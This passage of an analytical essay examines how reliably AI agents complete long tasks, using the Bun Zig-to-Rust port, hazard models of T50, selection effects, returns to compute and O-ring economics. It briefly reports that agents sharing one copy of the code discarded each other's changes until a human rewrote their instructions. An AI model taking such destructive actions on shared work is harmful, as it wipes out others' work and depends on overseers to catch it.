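Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before extending it to all 1,448. The average file represented about four hours of human work, which an agent with a 12-hour half-life would get right 79% of the time. At that rate, about 300 files would contain a fatal error, so the project depended more on finding and repairing errors than on avoiding them.

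Several kinds of checks did this. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. Two separate agents reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. The first draft took about two days, and none of it compiled. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, listed about 1,600 errors, and the agents fixed them in about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Bun's own test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks, then showed where the new version behaved differently from the old. The tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so the agents could use them without translation. Sumner merged the code once all the tests passed on all six platforms.

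In the constant-hazard model, the first unrepaired error ends the attempt. Here, a program that didn't compile was an ordinary intermediate stage. The agents could use the error messages to work out roughly where to look, and the original code to check the correct behaviour. They could repair one file without redoing the rest, so a mistake on the third day didn't undo the first two days' work.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner also read the agents' output and had Claude change the procedure when he found problems. About two minutes into the full run, agents that shared one copy of the code began to set aside and discard each other's changes, so he had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid the commands responsible. Without a supervisor, this fault could have ruined the work of every agent at once, so multiplying the agents' separate success rates would not have accounted for it.

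Some errors got past every check. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction ran in the test version but was missing from the version users receive. In another, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Under a strict pass-or-fail standard, any one of these errors would make the port a failure, but Sumner considered the port well worth doing.

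The port doesn't show how well agents would manage a project without an existing program to copy and a large test suite. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The estimate of three engineers for a year is Sumner's own, and he discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. He also says he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

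### Which tasks people choose

Researchers give agents tasks they expect them to handle, and they have more reason to be selective about long tasks, where a failure wastes more time. This selection can flatten a success curve even if the agent's hazard on each task stays the same. In the earlier example of an agent with half-lives of one hour on hard tasks and 16 hours on easy ones, the average success rate falls from 73% on one-hour tasks to 36% on eight-hour tasks. If people recognised three-quarters of the hard eight-hour tasks and withheld them, the agent would succeed on 57% of the eight-hour tasks it received.

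Selection also affects comparisons over time. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged in its November report that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned which requests work. But selection can also hide progress, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder work. In September, OpenAI noted that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. Without a fixed set of tasks, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

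Benchmarks have a selection problem of their own because, as Naam points out, they favour tasks whose results a program can judge.

A company could measure the hazard more directly by giving agents a random sample of its tasks and recording in advance how long each should take a person. It would also have to let some runs finish without help, even when they seemed to be going wrong, and repeat some tasks several times. This would be expensive, and it would be reckless for any task where a mistake could do lasting damage.

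Published success stories are an even more selective sample. If 20 companies each attempted a project with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would have a success to write about would be 88%. Sumner began his port as a week-long trial that he didn't expect to work, and he might not have written about it if it had failed. AISI's ten attempts are a much smaller achievement than the Bun port, but they are better evidence about reliability because AISI also counted the failures.

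## What the model implies about returns to capability

Since T50 is about 0.693/ε steps, halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete half the time, even if its score on a short test hardly changes. Sinha and colleagues infer that spending more on computing power may be worthwhile even when gains on short tests are shrinking.

Their experiments give this some support. In the running-sum task, the gains from larger models did not seem to shrink with size. But they tested at most four model sizes per family, so they didn't try to estimate how T50 grows with size.

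The conclusion also rests on the premise that an agent is worth more if it can finish longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be true because employers often pay people for their time. But at an hourly rate, 12 one-hour tasks pay as much as one 12-hour task, so the value of a longer T50 depends on the tasks the agent receives. The table shows the effect of doubling T50 from 12 hours to 24, assuming a constant hazard.

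| Task length | Success before | Success after | Increase in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 97% | 1.03 times |
| 12 hours | 50% | 71% | 1.4 times |
| 48 hours | 6% | 25% | 4 times |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 32 times |

A customer who can divide work into one-hour pieces and check each one gains little from the doubling. The increase is largest for three-week tasks, but an agent that completes 3% of them is still of little use unless failures are easy to detect. Customers gain most when their work is hard to divide and takes about as long as the agent's T50 or somewhat longer. It is unclear how much work fits that description. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, a LessWrong post, observes that people very rarely do months of software work without outside feedback.

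### The cost of halving the error rate

The formula relates T50 to the error rate ε but doesn't specify how hard it is to reduce ε. Suppose ε is inversely proportional to compute (the amount of calculation used to train and run the model) raised to the power 0.3. Ten times the compute then halves ε and doubles T50. A developer whose first model cost $10 million would have to spend $100 million to double its T50 and $1 billion to double it again.

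In this example, task length therefore has diminishing returns to compute, even though it has increasing returns to accuracy. Each tenfold increase in spending multiplies task length by the same factor. The developer can still profit if enough customers share the cost of training, but the formula for T50 doesn't show whether they will.

The result depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent | Compute needed to double T50 | Compute needed to raise T50 tenfold |
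|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | about 2,150 times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | about a million times | 10²⁰ times |

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, which matches the figure in the last row. He was describing scaling laws for language models, in which error means how badly a model predicts text. The chance of a fatal mistake in a task is a different quantity and can fall much faster.

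Growth in compute probably doesn't explain all of the increase in T50. If the compute behind leading models grew fourfold a year and T50 scaled as compute to the power 0.3, T50 would double every 20 months. METR has observed doubling times of seven months and, more recently, about four. For compute alone to explain those, the exponent would have to be about 0.9 or 1.5, respectively. More likely, better training methods, longer reasoning and better tools also reduced errors. These changed together from one model to the next, so we can't tell from the trend in T50 how much each contributed, or what would happen if growth in compute slowed.

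### One long task over time

For a customer with one particular job, equal doublings of T50 bring unequal gains in reliability. Under a constant hazard, each doubling raises the success rate on a fixed task to its square root, so a rate of 5% rises to 22%, 47%, 69%, 83%, 91% and 95% over six successive doublings. The next table follows a task that takes a person 40 hours, starting from the point where agents complete it 5% of the time.

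| Success on the 40-hour task | T50 required | Doublings since 5% | Months at 4 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 20 hours | 1.1 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 40 hours | 2.1 | 8 | 15 |
| 75% | 96 hours | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| 95% | 541 hours | 5.9 | 23 | 41 |
| 99% | 2,759 hours | 8.2 | 33 | 58 |

Raising the success rate on a task of any length from 5% to 95% requires a 58-fold increase in T50, which takes about two years at the faster pace and three and a half at the slower one.

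Progress on the task looks uneven although T50 grows steadily. Two doublings of T50 before the agent reached 5%, its success rate was 0.0006%, so anyone testing it on this task alone would have seen no progress. The largest gain from one doubling is from 25% to 50%. After that, each doubling adds less, and going from 50% to 95% takes nearly twice as long as going from 5% to 50%. A customer who can use an agent with a 50% success rate, perhaps because results are easy to check, could therefore start using one 15 to 26 months before a customer who needs 95%.

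### A floor under the error rate

Some errors may remain no matter how skilled the agent becomes. Instructions can be ambiguous, tools can fail, and a document the agent must rely on can be wrong. If a share ε₀ of steps fails fatally for such reasons, T50 cannot exceed about 0.693/ε₀. If ε₀ is 0.1%, the limit is about 693 steps.

Suppose an agent also makes avoidable errors on 1% of steps, and ten times the compute halves that part:

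| Compute | Avoidable errors | T50 with a 0.1% floor | T50 without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 63 steps | 69 steps |
| 10 | 0.5% | 115 | 138 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 198 | 277 |
| 1,000 | 0.125% | 308 | 554 |
| 10,000 | 0.063% | 426 | 1,109 |
| 100,000 | 0.031% | 528 | 2,218 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016% | 599 | 4,436 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lengthens T50 by 84%, and the last by only 14%. Returns look steep at first because avoidable errors far outnumber unavoidable ones.

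On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's T50 of 12 hours implies a total hazard of about 0.1% per human minute. Such a floor can't be higher than that, but it could be close. If a tenth of the present hazard were unavoidable, T50 would never exceed 120 hours, yet the next halving of avoidable errors would still raise it by 82%. METR could not distinguish that from a doubling, because its interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The steady growth of T50 so far is therefore weak evidence against a floor that would matter within a few doublings.

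Saying that the hazard rate has a floor is a stronger claim than saying that errors never disappear entirely. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, another LessWrong post, argues that any nonzero chance of an unrecoverable error makes the success rate approach zero on long enough tasks. That rules out an infinite T50, but if developers can keep halving that chance, T50 can keep doubling without limit.

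Some failures with causes outside the agent are still avoidable. A more capable agent may notice an ambiguous instruction and ask about it, or check a suspicious document against another source. Counting every failure caused by bad instructions or broken tools would therefore overstate the floor.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, expects reliability to come slowly. He told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work. He had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the technology was nearly ready. He estimates that his team at Tesla later gained two or three nines in roughly five years.

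Each added nine of reliability cuts ε to a tenth and so multiplies T50 by ten. If every nine takes equal work, T50 grows exponentially with work, even though people often cite Karpathy's account of self-driving as a case for low returns. Two or three nines in five years correspond to a doubling time of six to nine months, a range that includes METR's original estimate of seven. The match may be a coincidence, because Karpathy wasn't sure of the number of nines and driving isn't measured in human task time. Still, his account and Sinha and colleagues' describe the same curve.

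They differ in how much reliability they think a useful product needs. At Karpathy's pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take about seven to ten years. He thinks such standards apply wherever a failure would do serious harm, including in production software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. He doesn't think they apply to casual programming.

Patel objected that self-driving teams had to spend years on basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Karpathy was not fully persuaded, because the models still have many gaps. But he agreed that software is far easier to change and deploy than anything physical.

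If ε follows a power law in compute, each nine of reliability takes more compute than the one before, so equal work per nine can't mean equal compute. With an exponent of 0.3, the multiple is about 2,150. Each nine could still take the same number of years if compute and the other inputs kept growing exponentially, but it would take longer if their growth slowed.

### Growth faster than exponential

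The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the opposite tendency, setting aside any slowdown in inputs. Their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. In the model's default settings, each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. They argue that some AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite, which can't happen under exponential growth. METR's original paper contains a similar argument, quoted in a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

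AI Futures treats this separately from the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which would also bend the trend upwards, and from limits on chips, investment, skilled workers or data, which could bend it downwards.

Small differences in the assumption lead to very different forecasts. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 92% as long as the one before, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 50 months. After one year, however, T50 would be only about 1.2 times as long as under steady exponential growth, which is well within METR's margin of error. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing the corresponding setting in the AI Futures model from 0.92 to 1, which makes each doubling equally hard, moved the default forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. That model also includes other sources of acceleration.

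The argument from infinity is weak. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that it assumes superintelligence will arrive, when one could equally conclude that the present trend won't lead there. The argument also depends on how the horizon is defined. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon if it were measured relative to people, but METR's T50 measures absolute success. An AI that completed half of all thousand-year tasks could be far better than any person and still have a finite T50.

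A better argument is that long tasks mostly require the same skills as one another. Somebody who can run a one-year project may need to learn little more to run a two-year project, whereas moving from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks might require several new abilities. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* finds this plausible, since an agent that could do a week of real work might need only modest changes to do a year of it. But the post also notes that AI systems already pass many of the short work trials employers give people and still can't do most of the jobs. Success on short tasks is a much weaker predictor of success on long ones for AI than for people.

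Learning to recover from errors could also make T50 grow faster. With repair, T50 is about 0.693/(ε(1 − r)), where r is the share of errors the agent repairs. If the error rate ε and the unrepaired share 1 − r both halve every period, T50 quadruples every period, which is faster growth but still exponential. If ε stays at 1% while r rises steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, T50 goes from 139 steps to 173, 231, 347 and 693, and each increase is proportionally larger than the last. This growth ends when only irreparable errors remain. If 1% of errors can't be undone, T50 stops at about 6,900 steps unless the agent also makes fewer errors.

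In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton considers it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's measurements. One of the AI Futures forecasters replied that the data hardly distinguish the two kinds of growth and that their case for faster-than-exponential growth is mainly conceptual. They still disagreed about whether there are "meta-skills", such as long-term planning, that would help with projects of any length. This is the right point to disagree about, because the measured trend can't settle it and the constant-hazard model doesn't account for such skills. A skill that reduced errors only on tasks longer than a week would change the shape of the success curve.

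### Output that needs every part

Economists have studied the same multiplication of reliabilities in human work. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one reduces the value of the whole product. The O-ring was the rubber seal whose failure led to the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger. If n workers each preserve a share q of the product's value, the share that survives is qⁿ, as in Lusser's law.

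Kremer concluded that wages and output should rise steeply with skill, and that firms should match highly skilled workers with each other, because a careful worker adds more where colleagues rarely spoil the product. The same reasoning suggests that companies will pay much more for a slightly more reliable agent if its work feeds into a long process that otherwise goes well, but little more if another step usually fails.

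A ten-stage project succeeds 32% of the time if nine stages are 95% reliable and one is 50% reliable. Improving the weak stage to 95% raises success to 60%, while improving the other nine to 99% instead raises it only to 46%. If agents do the nine reliable stages and a person does the tenth, better agents make the person's performance more valuable. *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a 2026 discussion of Kremer's paper, uses this reasoning to explain how wider use of AI could raise pay. The effect would disappear if agents could also do the tenth stage.

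Two features of Kremer's theory limit the comparison. First, a mistake need not destroy all of the product's value. If each error reduces that value by 10%, an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong preserves about 90% of the value on average over 100 steps, even though it completes only 37% of runs without an error. Returns to reliability are much less steep for such work. The port of Bun, for example, was useful despite 19 regressions.

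The other is the assumption that quantity can't replace quality. According to Encyclopedia.com's *O-Ring Theory*, the model requires that several low-skill workers can't do the job of one high-skill worker. This often doesn't hold for agents, because a cheap model can try many times or, as in MAKER, vote on each step. Where results are easy to check, a more capable agent therefore has a smaller advantage over many attempts by a cheaper one than the O-ring formula suggests. Kremer's assumption is more realistic for research plans and software architecture, which are harder to check.

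### Longer tasks and harder ones

The most serious objection to the returns argument is that long tasks may require abilities that short steps never test. An agent could carry out every instruction correctly and still choose the wrong plan, misjudge which result matters, or fail to learn from its first week of work. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* raises this objection about software engineering, which ranges from making a web page to inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Improvement at the first may be weak evidence of progress towards the second.

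METR's tasks don't separate length from difficulty. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* compares a three-second task (picking out a shell script from four filenames) with an eight-hour task (making a financial program 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors). The second has more steps and also requires knowledge that the first does not. Adding levels to a video game is closer to a pure increase in length. The post argues that exponential growth in time horizons should continue if random errors are the main obstacle. If difficulty is the main obstacle, growth may speed up until random errors limit it again.

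Suppose an agent has a T50 of 100 hours on tasks that it knows how to do, but 40% of 40-hour tasks require a skill it lacks. It completes 76% of the 40-hour tasks it knows how to do, or 45% of all 40-hour tasks. Halving its error rate raises the overall figure to 52%, and eliminating errors raises it to 60%. Learning the missing skill at the original error rate raises it to 76%. The missing skill limits success like the floor described earlier, except that training can remove this limit.

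Hilton offers a model of difficulty that explains METR's data about as well as a constant hazard. In it, a long task is as hard as its hardest subtask. Suppose a task has n subtasks, each with a random difficulty, and the agent's ability is equal to the highest of m random draws from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its highest draw beats the task's. All n + m draws are equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is

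m / (m + n)

This is METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a T50 of m subtasks. METR's comparison of curves implied a slope of about 0.84 for all agents, which is closer to Hilton's 1 than to the 1.22 that approximates a constant hazard. Timing errors also make slopes shallower, so the closer match isn't strong evidence for Hilton's account.

Success still rises with T50 in this model, but more gradually. Raising the success rate on a fixed task from 5% to 95% takes 8.5 doublings of T50 instead of 5.9. That is nearly three years if T50 doubles every four months, and nearly five if it doubles every seven. Neither rerunning the agent nor reducing its random slips on the easy parts would help with a subtask beyond its ability.

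The objection therefore defeats the version of the returns argument that infers success on long projects from accuracy on short steps. The BOBA coding tests, where the difficulty lay in particular requests, support the objection. It only weakens the version based on growth in METR's T50, because the tasks behind T50 already demand some planning and judgement. T50 has grown about 200-fold since GPT-4, so agents have been quickly acquiring whatever abilities those tasks require.

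That evidence stops at tasks of about 30 hours, and a program can score nearly all of them. In its November update, METR found models weaker at work that calls for judgement. If month-long projects depend mostly on judgement, T50 could keep doubling on the benchmark while success on those projects hardly changes.

### If the hazard falls or rises

Suppose a more capable agent has a lower hazard at every moment of a task, but the hazard keeps the same shape. Halving it then multiplies T50 by 2^(1/k), where k is the within-task shape. To raise success on a fixed task from 5% to 95%, the accumulated risk has to fall to 1/58 of its original level whatever the value of k. That takes 5.9 halvings. But someone who tracks progress by doublings of T50 will see a different number:

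| Within-task shape k | Hazard during a task | Growth of T50 per halving of the hazard | Doublings of T50 from 5% to 95% | Months at 4 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falling | 3.2 times | 9.8 | 39 | 68 |
| 1 | Constant | 2 times | 5.9 | 23 | 41 |
| 2 | Rising | 1.4 times | 2.9 | 12 | 21 |

If the hazard falls over the course of a task, T50 grows quickly as agents improve, but this growth overstates how soon they will be reliable. If the hazard rises, each halving of the hazard adds less to T50, but agents go from almost always failing a task to almost always completing it in far fewer doublings of T50.

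The pooled results and Zhao's analysis of repeated runs could both be right, since they measure different quantities. If the hazard rises within each task and tasks of equal length differ widely in difficulty, the success rate on one particular job might rise from 5% to 95% within a year, while the average for all jobs of that length took more than three years to rise as much. A company would then see agents master its jobs one after another, and human task length would be a poor predictor of when they mastered each one. The company would learn more about when to delegate a given job from testing agents repeatedly on its own recurring work than from METR's T50.

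*On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes the falling hazard and argues that larger models make fewer errors per step without changing how errors build up over a long task. It attributes this to the way current agents reread a growing record of their work at each step, and forecasts that they will not have a 50% chance of completing month-long plans until about January 2029. The post makes an exception for continual learning, the ability to keep learning skills from experience after training. An agent that learned during a project might become less likely to fail as it went on, as people often do. A forecast based on today's success curves would then underestimate its chances on its longest tasks.
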